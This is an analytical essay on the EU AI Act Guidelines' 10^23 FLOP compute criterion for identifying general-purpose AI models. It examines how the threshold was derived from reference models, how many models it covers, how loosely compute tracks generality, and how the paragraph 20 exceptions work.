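Under the Guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, which is strict for anyone modifying a large model without systemic risk. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the limit based on the actual figure would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 90 times higher. By keeping its compute figure secret, the original provider can therefore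 make customers who modify its model more likely to count as providers.

The one-third limit may also be too high to identify the changes that matter. The Commission says that a modifier should become a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Erben and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its total compute for training after the main run, largely to improve its reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used in the main run, so another company doing the same later training would have stayed below the limit, despite turning an ordinary language model into a reasoning model.

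Compute is only an indirect measure of such changes. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study for the JRC, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest either comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models directly, or using measures such as compute and data to predict how much the behaviour will change. They consider prediction generally faster and cheaper, but want experiments to establish how accurate it is. They also conclude that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, so any fraction would be partly a policy choice.

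### Checking a provider's figure

Erben and colleagues warn that no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different kinds of model and training. Under their proposal, the provider would make two estimates, one from each formula, and regulators would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). In the study's annex, however, they recommend the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. For Llama 3.2 1B, the geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23. Both are above the threshold, but the second is close enough that, within the 30% margin, the actual figure could be below it.

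Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates should count as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. The gap for Llama 3.2 1B is just below that threshold, at a factor of 9.9. There is no reason to think Meta misreported anything, so a gap this large can apparently arise from an unusual training process and a wrong guess about utilisation.

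Another weakness of reporting two estimates is that they may not be independent. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the model processes per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they use 6 × P for the operations per token and put the result into the first formula, the chip speeds cancel out and they get 6 × P × D again. The two estimates then agree exactly, even if the token count is wrong. For an independent check, the regulator needs evidence from another source, such as electricity use or a cloud company's records. Erben and colleagues discuss both but note, on cloud records, that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

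These proposals were for the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission did not adopt the requirement for two estimates. A provider that reaches 10^25 must notify the Commission, give its estimate to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. Providers do not have to notify the Commission at 10^23. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, but a company that estimates its model's compute at 9 × 10^22 will usually conclude that this duty doesn't apply to it, and the Commission would then have to notice the model on its own.

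Outsiders often can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Epoch AI's count, reported by The Stack, included 126 doubtful cases. Employees may know more, and Erben and colleagues recommended protected channels for whistleblowers. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

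## How one billion parameters became 10^23 operations

The Commission derived the 10^23 FLOP threshold from recital 98, which specifies a billion parameters but gives no figure for "a large amount of data". The AI Office, and later the Commission, filled this gap by looking at how much compute developers of small models use.

### How much data is "a large amount"?

For a model with a billion parameters, rearranging the usual formula (six operations per parameter per token) gives the number of training tokens:

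D ≈ C / (6 × 10^9)

The April threshold of 10^22 FLOP therefore implies about 1.7 trillion tokens, and the July threshold of 10^23 about 17 trillion. By raising the threshold tenfold, the Commission in effect decided that a "large" amount of data was ten times what the AI Office had assumed three months earlier.

An older rule of thumb gives a figure about 800 times lower than the July threshold. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model when there are roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. A billion-parameter model would then need 20 billion tokens, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. In April the EU AI Office gave a language model trained with 10^20 FLOP as an example of a model it would not presume to be general-purpose.

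The rule is a poor guide to what "large" means, however, because it minimises only the cost of training and leaves out the cost of use. A company that expects millions of people to use a small model has good reason to train it for much longer, because the extra training is paid for once and the smaller model saves money on every answer. Developers of the language models in the Commission's sample used between about 40 and 3,000 times as much data per parameter as the rule recommends.

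Recital 98 is compatible with any of these thresholds. The European Commission chose 10^23 FLOP based on current practice, describing it as typical for billion-parameter models trained on large amounts of data "as of the time of writing".

### The eight reference models

In an annex to the Guidelines, the European Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed, widely used models with "approximately one billion parameters". The last column below is an additional calculation of the compute that a model with exactly one billion parameters would need for the same number of tokens.

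| Model | Type | Parameters | Training tokens or chip time | Commission's estimate (FLOP) | Same tokens, 1 billion parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| B | Image | 1 billion | 200,000 hours | 10^23 | – |
| C | Language | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| D | Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
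| E | Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| F | Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| G | Language | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| H | Language | 1 billion | 370,000 hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | – |

One billion parameters corresponds only very roughly to 10^23 operations. The largest of the eight models has more than six times as many parameters as the smallest, yet it took the least compute. Most of the variation between the language models comes from the amount of training data, which recital 98 does not specify.

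10^23 FLOP is a fairly good estimate of the compute developers typically use to train a small model. The median of the Commission's figures is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Adjusting the six models with known token counts to exactly one billion parameters puts three above the threshold and three below, with a median of 9 × 10^22. Model H, which is probably Llama 3.2 1B, would be a fourth below the threshold if its compute were calculated from Meta's token count instead of the chip hours.

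But a typical value is an odd choice for a minimum. If billion-parameter models typically take 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of them take less, and the criterion then indicates that they are not general-purpose. The Commission could reply that a model with less training data than usual was not trained on "a large amount" of data, but then even the 12 trillion tokens used for Model F would be too few for a billion-parameter model. The Commission used Model A to justify the criterion, yet Model A fails it, despite having almost four times as many parameters as recital 98 mentions and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data. A threshold meant to include the models that recital 98 describes would be near the bottom of the range, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in this sample.

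The sample is also small, and the models in it are probably not all independent. Models C and E have the same token count, which suggests that they are two sizes of one product, and they have the two highest figures in the last column. Without them, the median of that column falls to 6.6 × 10^22. The European Commission doesn't explain how it chose the eight models.

The Commission also doesn't report how many tasks any of these models can do. Its annex is evidence of how much compute developers use to train small models, not of how much a model needs to become general. The only link to generality is the recital's assumption that a billion parameters and a lot of data are enough to make a model general.

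### From 10^22 to 10^23 in three months

In April the EU AI Office had based its proposal on four models. Two were language models with about a billion parameters, which took 2 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The other two reappear in July as Models A and B. The AI Office concluded that models of this size typically take about 10^22 FLOP. That figure fits the first two reasonably well, but the other two took roughly 7 and 12 times as much.

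Its standard example of a general-purpose model was a language model trained on broad internet text with 10^23 FLOP. The AI Office thought it unlikely that anyone could rebut the presumption for such a model. The same model does not meet the July criterion, which requires compute *greater* than 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission explains the increase in a footnote. Non-commercial actors, such as academic groups and research non-profits, had trained several of the April examples purely for research, using less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission therefore considered them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". It dropped two models and added six. The explanation doesn't quite match the change, because three of the four April models were below 10^23 FLOP and one of those, Model A, is still in the sample.

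Dropping the two research models was enough to move the threshold. The geometric mean of the remaining two is 9.5 × 10^22, almost exactly the new figure. But one of them generates images and the other has 3.8 billion parameters, so the AI Office's sample no longer contained a language model of the size named in the recital. The six additions supplied models of that size and left the result about the same.

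The footnote's reason concerns whom the law should burden rather than how general a model is. A model is no less versatile because a university trained it, and the definition in Article 3(63) applies regardless of who developed the model. Its exclusion for research ends once the model is on the market. The Commission offered no evidence that models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP can do fewer things than the AI Office had assumed in April. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the Commission chose the sample according to which models should be in scope, then used it to set the threshold that indicates which models are in scope.

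It is reasonable to look only at commercial models. "Large" is a relative term, and Chapter V applies to models on the market, so it makes sense to compare a model with those that companies sell. FIZ Karlsruhe notes that placing a model on the market requires supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and argues that giving a model away without monetising it should generally not count. But if that interpretation is right, the Act already excludes most academic models, whatever their compute, and the higher threshold would mainly help companies with models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

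Sparing those companies may still be good policy, because some of them will have spent very little on training. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at December 2023 cloud prices, well above the $70,000 implied by Heim and Koessler's figures. On either estimate, training at the April threshold would have cost a tenth as much, so that threshold would have imposed legal duties on some very cheap projects. Citing these low costs would have been a more open way to justify the higher threshold than changing the sample.

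### What respondents said about the level

The April consultation asked whether 10^22 FLOP was a reasonable threshold and how many models and organisations it would cover. The four responses discussed earlier disagree about whether it should go up or down. AFME accepted the figure for now, while FIZ Karlsruhe feared that capable models would fall below it. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^23, makes that problem worse.

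Microsoft had the opposite concern, warning in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that a compute threshold could bring in "an overly broad set of models". It suggested no other figure for general-purpose models, but asked the EU to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. BSA feared that a rigid number would misidentify which companies the law covers.

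None of the four proposed 10^23 or estimated how many models would be covered. FIZ Karlsruhe thought a reliable estimate was impossible because fine-tuning is easy and because one entry on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, can represent many adapted or compressed variants. The push for a higher number may have come from elsewhere, since the Commission also took advice from the JRC's experts and presented a version of the Guidelines to the member states on 30 June 2025.

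### How many models the threshold covers

Epoch AI has the best counts of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues identified 81 such models and another 86 that might qualify. By July 2025, the count had risen to 201 confirmed and 126 possible models, according to The Stack. The confirmed total was doubling about once a year, though some of the increase may reflect better searching.

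The April threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have covered many more models. Rahman and colleagues found that hundreds already exceeded it by early 2024, so raising it tenfold probably exempted more than half of the known models that the AI Office had proposed to include.

The July 2025 figures are now out of date. Epoch AI has expanded its database to over 3,600 models of all sizes and still labels those above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale", but its overview gives no total for that group. If the confirmed count has kept doubling every year, it will have reached about 500 by December 2026. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

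These figures include some models that are not general-purpose under the Guidelines because they fail the condition about outputs. Examples are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go and in 2017 became the first models to exceed 10^23 FLOP. Seven of the 81 models in the 2024 count were not trained on language or text, and some of the "language" models predict protein sequences. Other models may never have been on the EU market.

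The searches also miss models, particularly small ones. Rahman and colleagues searched Hugging Face only for models with at least a billion parameters, and left models with fewer than 3 billion off their list of possible cases. Seven of the eight reference models from which the Commission derived its threshold have fewer than 3 billion, so an undisclosed model of their size would not have made the list. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem in its projections, because the further a threshold falls behind the most advanced models, the less likely developers are to document the models just above it.

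The estimates are rough even for documented models. Epoch AI calls an estimate "confident" if it is within a factor of three of the true value, and "speculative" if it is within a factor of 30. A model with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore be below the threshold.

The 2024 data do indicate who is affected. Companies alone had developed 71 of the 81 models and academic institutions alone only two, so a threshold higher than 10^23 would have exempted few universities from the duties. American organisations developed 43 models and Chinese ones 19, while at most 13 came from the EU, even if every multinational collaboration is counted. Of the 38 models that anyone could download, 86% were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, so many models just above the threshold may qualify for the open-source exemption.

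### A threshold tied to current practice

Developers train small models on more and more data, so the size at which a model crosses the threshold keeps falling. With 36 trillion training tokens, as in Models C and E, a language model reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 460 million parameters. With 100 trillion, it would need only 170 million. Model C has crossed the threshold with 600 million parameters, well below the one billion named in recital 98.

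If the Commission leaves the threshold alone, the criterion will cover ever smaller models, and the recital's one billion parameters will become a worse guide to which models are covered. If it raises the threshold in line with training practice, some existing models will stop meeting the criterion although they have not changed. Suppose 36 trillion tokens became the norm for billion-parameter models. The Commission's method would then give a threshold of about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Models D, F and G would no longer meet the criterion.

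A moving threshold makes more sense for systemic risk, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities, but not generality, by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues note that Article 51(3) also provides for updating the 10^25 threshold as technology develops.

Adjusting the 10^23 threshold to follow developers' use of data could even move it in the wrong direction. If training becomes more efficient, regulators who want to keep covering the same capabilities have reason to lower the threshold. Rahman and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need to rise, but only to stay focused on the most advanced models, which is not the purpose of the 10^23 figure.

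Erben and colleagues recommended reviewing the systemic-risk threshold twice a year. The European Commission has promised to review the Guidelines "as soon as it becomes necessary", but has not set a date. The record on the systemic-risk threshold suggests that changing the 10^23 threshold could take a while. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the higher threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. A similar delay at 10^23 would let companies plan around a stable number, but it would also bring in more models with half the parameters legislators had in mind.

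## How well training compute tracks generality

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP makes sense only if models above it can usually do more kinds of things than models below it. Researchers have repeatedly found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but the link is loose, and the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Most of these studies measure how well models perform, which is not quite the same as how many different things they can do.

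### Why more compute tends to mean more breadth

"Scaling laws" describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute to train it. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly tend to have lower error. The comparison measures error by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

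Predicting text well takes many skills, because the next word may belong to a French contract, a recipe or a computer program. But training compute is less closely linked to performance on actual tasks than to prediction error. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one.

Training compute tracks average performance across many tasks better than performance on single tasks, which partly supports the Commission's approach. Performance on one task depends on incidental factors, such as whether the developer included similar examples in the training data. Across many tasks these factors partly cancel out, and the effect of compute remains. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models partly by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Compute is still an imperfect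 measure, but its weakness as a predictor of single-task performance matters less under that definition.

A developer can improve one skill in a small model with little extra training compute, but small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across subjects. Erben and colleagues cite research in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics with only about 2% more training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Another study they cite found that reasoning improved over a broader range of tests at about 1.6 billion parameters.

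Other evidence suggests that models' abilities mostly rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, this score explained about 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions suggest some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images.

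Ho and colleagues found that this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is how efficiently its developer uses that compute. The average estimate of k implies that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But that average comes from only three families of Llama models, which gave quite different values.

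This evidence does not show that compute separates general models from narrow ones. Almost all of it comes from language models, which are already fairly general, and a model can have a high average score but still do poorly on some tasks. The trend is also a straight line with no jump, so the data give no reason to treat 10^23 FLOP as the point where generality begins.

### How fast the required compute falls

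Developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, which raise b in the formula above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^23 FLOP when the Commission published the Guidelines in July 2025 would take less than 10^22 by December 2026, which is below even the threshold the AI Office had proposed in April 2025.

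The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues followed the most capable models and left out distilled ones. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute anyone has yet used to reach a given level of capability. This measure is more relevant to a fixed threshold, because a regulator wants to know how little compute a general model might need. But the figure of 60× per year depends on weights the author chose subjectively, so it is better read as a sign that the rate could be high than as a measurement.

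Progress is probably slower among small models. Previous research estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Combining their results with estimates from other studies, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale. Much of the rest came from innovations that help more as compute grows. For instance, an LSTM, an older type of network, needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of accuracy. It needed 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

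This helps the Commission, because its threshold of 10^23 FLOP is far below the frontier and may therefore go out of date more slowly than the frontier figures suggest. It is unclear how much more slowly, because the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and 10^23 FLOP is closer to the frontier than to any of their experiments. They also concentrated on network design, whereas small models have recently gained a lot from distillation.

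Researchers sometimes correct for efficiency by using "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Effective compute would be a better proxy for ability, but Heim and Koessler note that it is much harder to measure. A provider would have to know how efficient its method was compared with some reference method, so the check would no longer be simple.

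### Seven models, scored and counted

Scores on the JRC's test of generality can be compared directly with training compute. The table lists the average scores that Burden and colleagues report for seven models on four broad abilities, alongside each model's training compute as estimated with the usual formula.

| Model | Average score | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
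| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 6.6 × 10^22 | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | 1.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.85 | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 8.7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

DeepSeek made its four models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their compute figures are therefore based on Alibaba's published total of up to 18 trillion training tokens, plus about a trillion tokens of mathematical text for the two smallest models. DeepSeek's fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples, adds very little compute.

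Within each family, models trained with more compute score higher, but this pattern doesn't hold across families. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 44 times as much compute to train. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B with a twenty-fourth of the compute. Llama 3.2 3B and the smallest DeepSeek model used nearly equal amounts of compute, yet their scores are half a point apart.

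The factor of 44 overstates the difference in training compute, because the small model learned from DeepSeek-R1. By DeepSeek's figures, the main training run behind R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and later training brought the total to roughly 4 × 10^24. If all of this is counted toward the small model, Llama 3.1 405B used only about 8 times as much compute. But that understates the difference, since one teacher can train any number of students. The underlying problem, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts it, is that distillation "decouples" what a model can do from its original training run. The scores also don't measure knowledge, where the larger model probably has an advantage.

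The comparison is weaker evidence against the 10^23 threshold than it first appears. The 7-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 405B are both above the threshold, so the criterion treats them alike, which fits their similar scores. The only model below the threshold also has the lowest score, though its position there is uncertain because the Commission's estimate from chip hours is much higher.

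Burden and colleagues plotted ability against compute, but the compute figures in their chart can't be right. The axis runs from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, while the published figures for the same models run from 6.6 × 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25. Perhaps someone entered trillions of tokens as billions, which would roughly explain the gap. A uniform error of that kind would not change the shape of the curves or the finding that some abilities appear at lower compute than others. However, the chart is not a reliable guide to what a model can do at 10^23 FLOP.

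### Training after pre-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then improve it in other ways. Since late 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and this shift has weakened the link between compute and ability in the most advanced models.

According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. But Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, says in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, later training accounts for most of the rise from GPT-4o's score of 1.77 to o3's 2.51. By Ho and colleagues' average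 value of k, achieving the same rise through scale alone would have taken about 80 times as much compute. Estimates based on each of their three Llama families range from 40 to almost 500 times.

The effect continued into 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Growth in compute alone doesn't explain the difference, because Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020.

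The Commission's count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, at least the part that updates the model's parameters. But it weights every operation equally, even though an operation in reinforcement learning may add far more to some abilities than one in pre-training.

This is a serious problem for anyone using compute to rank the best models, but it matters less for deciding whether a model is general. GPT-4o was plainly a general-purpose model before OpenAI turned it into a reasoning model, since it could already write, translate, summarise and program. The later training made it much better at difficult problems.

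### Compute spent on answering

A model can also do better if it uses more compute on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. Training compute does not include this extra compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to the compute used for answering. As an illustration rather than a measurement, it suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that can produce many answers and reason at length.

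*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a model below a threshold could become as powerful as those above it by using more compute when it runs. But it adds that the gains level off unless researchers work hard to overcome each plateau. A model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of the extra compute if given 100,000 times as much. The extra compute is also expensive every time someone uses the model, although Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast.

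Giving a model more time to answer probably improves its performance within a subject more than it widens the range of subjects it can handle. An hour of extra computation will not teach Hungarian to a model that did not learn it in training. Sampling many answers helps most where someone can check which one is right, as in mathematics and programming, and much less in tasks such as writing a letter of condolence.

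The AI Act also defines a *model*, and the customer often decides how much compute a model uses to answer. If the threshold included this compute, the same model would be general-purpose for one customer and not for another. Erben and colleagues leave it out for a similar reason, because companies that build on a model often add these techniques after its release. Erben and colleagues would count the compute if developers used the same techniques during training.

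### The critics of 2024

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a July 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarised the argument for policymakers: better data, fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without much extra compute, and a model's risk depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do.

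Cohere's main evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The comparison is still a good example of progress in efficiency, but a much less dramatic one than the parameter counts suggest. Training either model also took well over 10^23 FLOP. Cohere was not a neutral observer, since it sells AI models and used one of its own as another example.

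Later events have supported part of this criticism. Distilled models and GPT-5 show that compute and ability can diverge even further than they had in 2024. Cohere also said that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in force, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the United States. But dozens of models have now reached 10^25, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 by the end of 2028. Compute also still matters, since the leading developers would not otherwise be increasing their use of it fivefold every year.

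The critics, however, were writing about risk, and about thresholds 100 to 1,000 times higher than the Commission's, so much of their case does not apply to a test of generality. A model's safety training and its users may affect how dangerous it is, but they do not change whether it can do a wide range of tasks. The argument that a fixed number goes out of date does apply, and it is the one that matters most for the 10^23 criterion.

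### A first filter or a definition?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold is only a first filter to pick out models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler, who recommended using it this way, accuse Hooker of overlooking this function. Erben and colleagues similarly answer her by pointing out that the Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it turns out to pose a systemic risk, and that regular reviews can adjust the threshold.

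*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a rough threshold does little harm when it triggers only procedural duties such as registration. At worst, some companies usually do more paperwork than regulators intended. Rules that restrict what a company may do with its model would need a more careful test.

These replies work reasonably well for models above 10^23 FLOP. The duties are mostly paperwork, and a provider who thinks its model is narrow has good reason to say so. After a model passes the compute threshold, the definition in Article 3(63) still determines whether it is legally a general-purpose model.

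The reply that the threshold is only a filter is much weaker for models below it. Further assessment can clear a model wrongly flagged as general-purpose, but a general-purpose model that the filter misses may never be assessed further. A provider whose model falls below the threshold will usually conclude that Chapter V does not apply, so the threshold will often be the only test anyone carries out, even though it is only indicative.

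This problem is less severe at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a general-purpose model just below that threshold must still keep documentation and publish a training-data summary, which the Commission can examine. Below 10^23 FLOP, there is no lower tier of duties for general-purpose models. The argument that compute is only a filter came from a debate about which general-purpose models deserve extra scrutiny. It is much weaker when the threshold influences whether a provider has any of these duties.

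### Which error is growing

The criterion can wrongly include narrow models above the threshold or miss general models below it. Nobody seems to have published a count of either error, so any judgment about which is becoming more common has to rely on trends.

The number of narrow models above 10^23 FLOP is probably rising. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so more specialised companies can afford a training run of that size. But the Commission's condition about outputs excludes many of these models, leaving mainly those that produce text, speech, images or video for a single purpose, such as transcription. Many companies that want a narrow text product build on someone else's general model, which is cheaper than training their own.

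General models below the threshold are likely to become more common, and the JRC scores give a rough idea of how quickly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the everyday ChatGPT model of 2023, scores 2.30. Llama 3.2 3B, released in September 2024, scores 2.35 and took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If GPT-3.5 Turbo is a fair standard for a general model, 10^23 FLOP was quite a good threshold in late 2024. Two years later, the same score would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP if efficiency doubles every year, or about 5 × 10^21 if it improves sixfold every year, both well below the threshold.

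This calculation depends on one distilled model and on uncalibrated scores, and a stricter standard would change the result. Burden and colleagues favour a cut-off of 4.0, and the lowest-compute model to pass it took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By that standard, the threshold was initially far too low, and the compute needed to train a general model would have to fall much further before any such model fell below the threshold.

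Large companies keep training their small models on more data, so their next small models may stay above 10^23 FLOP even though they could reach a given score with less compute. General models below that level are more likely to come from developers with little money, or from companies that cut down and distil larger models.

The criterion's growing weakness is probably that it misses general models trained with compute below the threshold. These models are also harder to notice than the narrow ones it wrongly includes, because a provider can complain about being included but has no reason to come forward when its model is missed.

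## What the rules do when compute and generality disagree

The European Commission expected its criterion to misclassify some models, so paragraph 20 of its Guidelines allows exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has significant generality and can competently perform such a range. In both cases, the definition in Article 3(63) takes precedence over the criterion.

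The drafting is careless. Both sentences start from "a general-purpose AI model", so the first, read literally, describes general-purpose models that are not general-purpose models. The Commission presumably meant any AI model.

The word "exceptionally" is a bigger problem because it could be either a prediction that such cases will be rare or a condition that the provider's case must be unusual. The prediction is the better reading, because Article 3(63) contains no such condition. A model that can do only one thing falls outside the definition no matter how many similar models do too. If small general models become common, as seems likely, the exception will apply to all of them.

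### The ten examples

The European Commission illustrates the criterion with ten examples, one in scope and nine out of scope. The table sorts them by compute and range of ability.

| Training compute | Wide range of tasks | Narrow set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | **In scope:** text model trained on broad internet data | **Out, despite meeting the criterion:** transcribing speech, generating speech from text, upscaling images, repairing damaged images, generating music with lyrics, generating sound effects. **Out, and fails the criterion on outputs:** playing chess or video games, modelling weather or physical systems |
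| 10^23 FLOP or less | **In scope under paragraph 20:** no example | **Out:** text model trained with 10^22 FLOP |

Seven of the ten models meet the criterion, but six of those seven are exceptions. The Commission evidently chose them to illustrate the exceptions, so they don't show how common narrow models are. The examples give providers a fair idea of what a narrow model looks like but not of what a small general one looks like, because the Commission assumes that the only model below the threshold cannot do a wide range of tasks. All ten models are also at least a factor of ten away from the threshold.

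Chapter V can apply to a model even if its provider trained it for one purpose. The Commission excludes a transcription model only if transcribing is all it can do competently. If the model can also summarise the recording, translate it and answer questions about it, it may well be general-purpose.

The music generator meets the criterion only because the Commission counts sung lyrics as speech. An otherwise identical model that produced only instrumental music would not meet it. Both models are out of scope if they are narrow, but it is not obvious that they are narrow. A music generator can produce a film score, an advertising jingle or a lullaby, much as an image generator can produce many kinds of picture. The Commission has to decide what counts as a task in order to treat pictures as many tasks and music as one, and the same problem made a task list unattractive.

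The sound-effects model can generate speech, but it cannot stay consistent through a short conversation. It still meets the criterion, because the condition about outputs does not require the speech to be good. Quality matters only at the next step, when the Commission considers what the model can do competently. This example is the closest the Guidelines come to explaining "competently".

A model can also be general without producing any of the listed outputs. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that controls many kinds of robot and follows spoken instructions, but generates no language or images. The model would not meet the criterion, but paragraph 20 might still bring it into scope if it could competently cook, clean and assemble furniture.

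### From a presumption to an indication

In April 2025, the EU AI Office proposed to presume that models that met the threshold were general-purpose and that models below it were not. Evidence could rebut either presumption. In July, the Commission replaced both with the indicative criterion.

A presumption determines who has to produce evidence. Under the April draft, the provider of a narrow model above the threshold would have had to show that the model was narrow, while the Commission would have had to show that a model below the threshold was general. If neither produced evidence, the model would have been classified by its training compute alone.

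The July text does not assign the burden of proof at 10^23 FLOP. To fine a provider, the Commission presumably has to prove that the model meets Article 3(63), as authorities normally have to prove that someone broke the law. A compute figure alone might not be enough. Even for a broad text model trained with ten times the threshold compute, the Commission concludes only that it "likely is" general-purpose. This burden on the Commission helps the provider of a narrow model above the threshold, but the provider of a small model has lost the protection of the second presumption.

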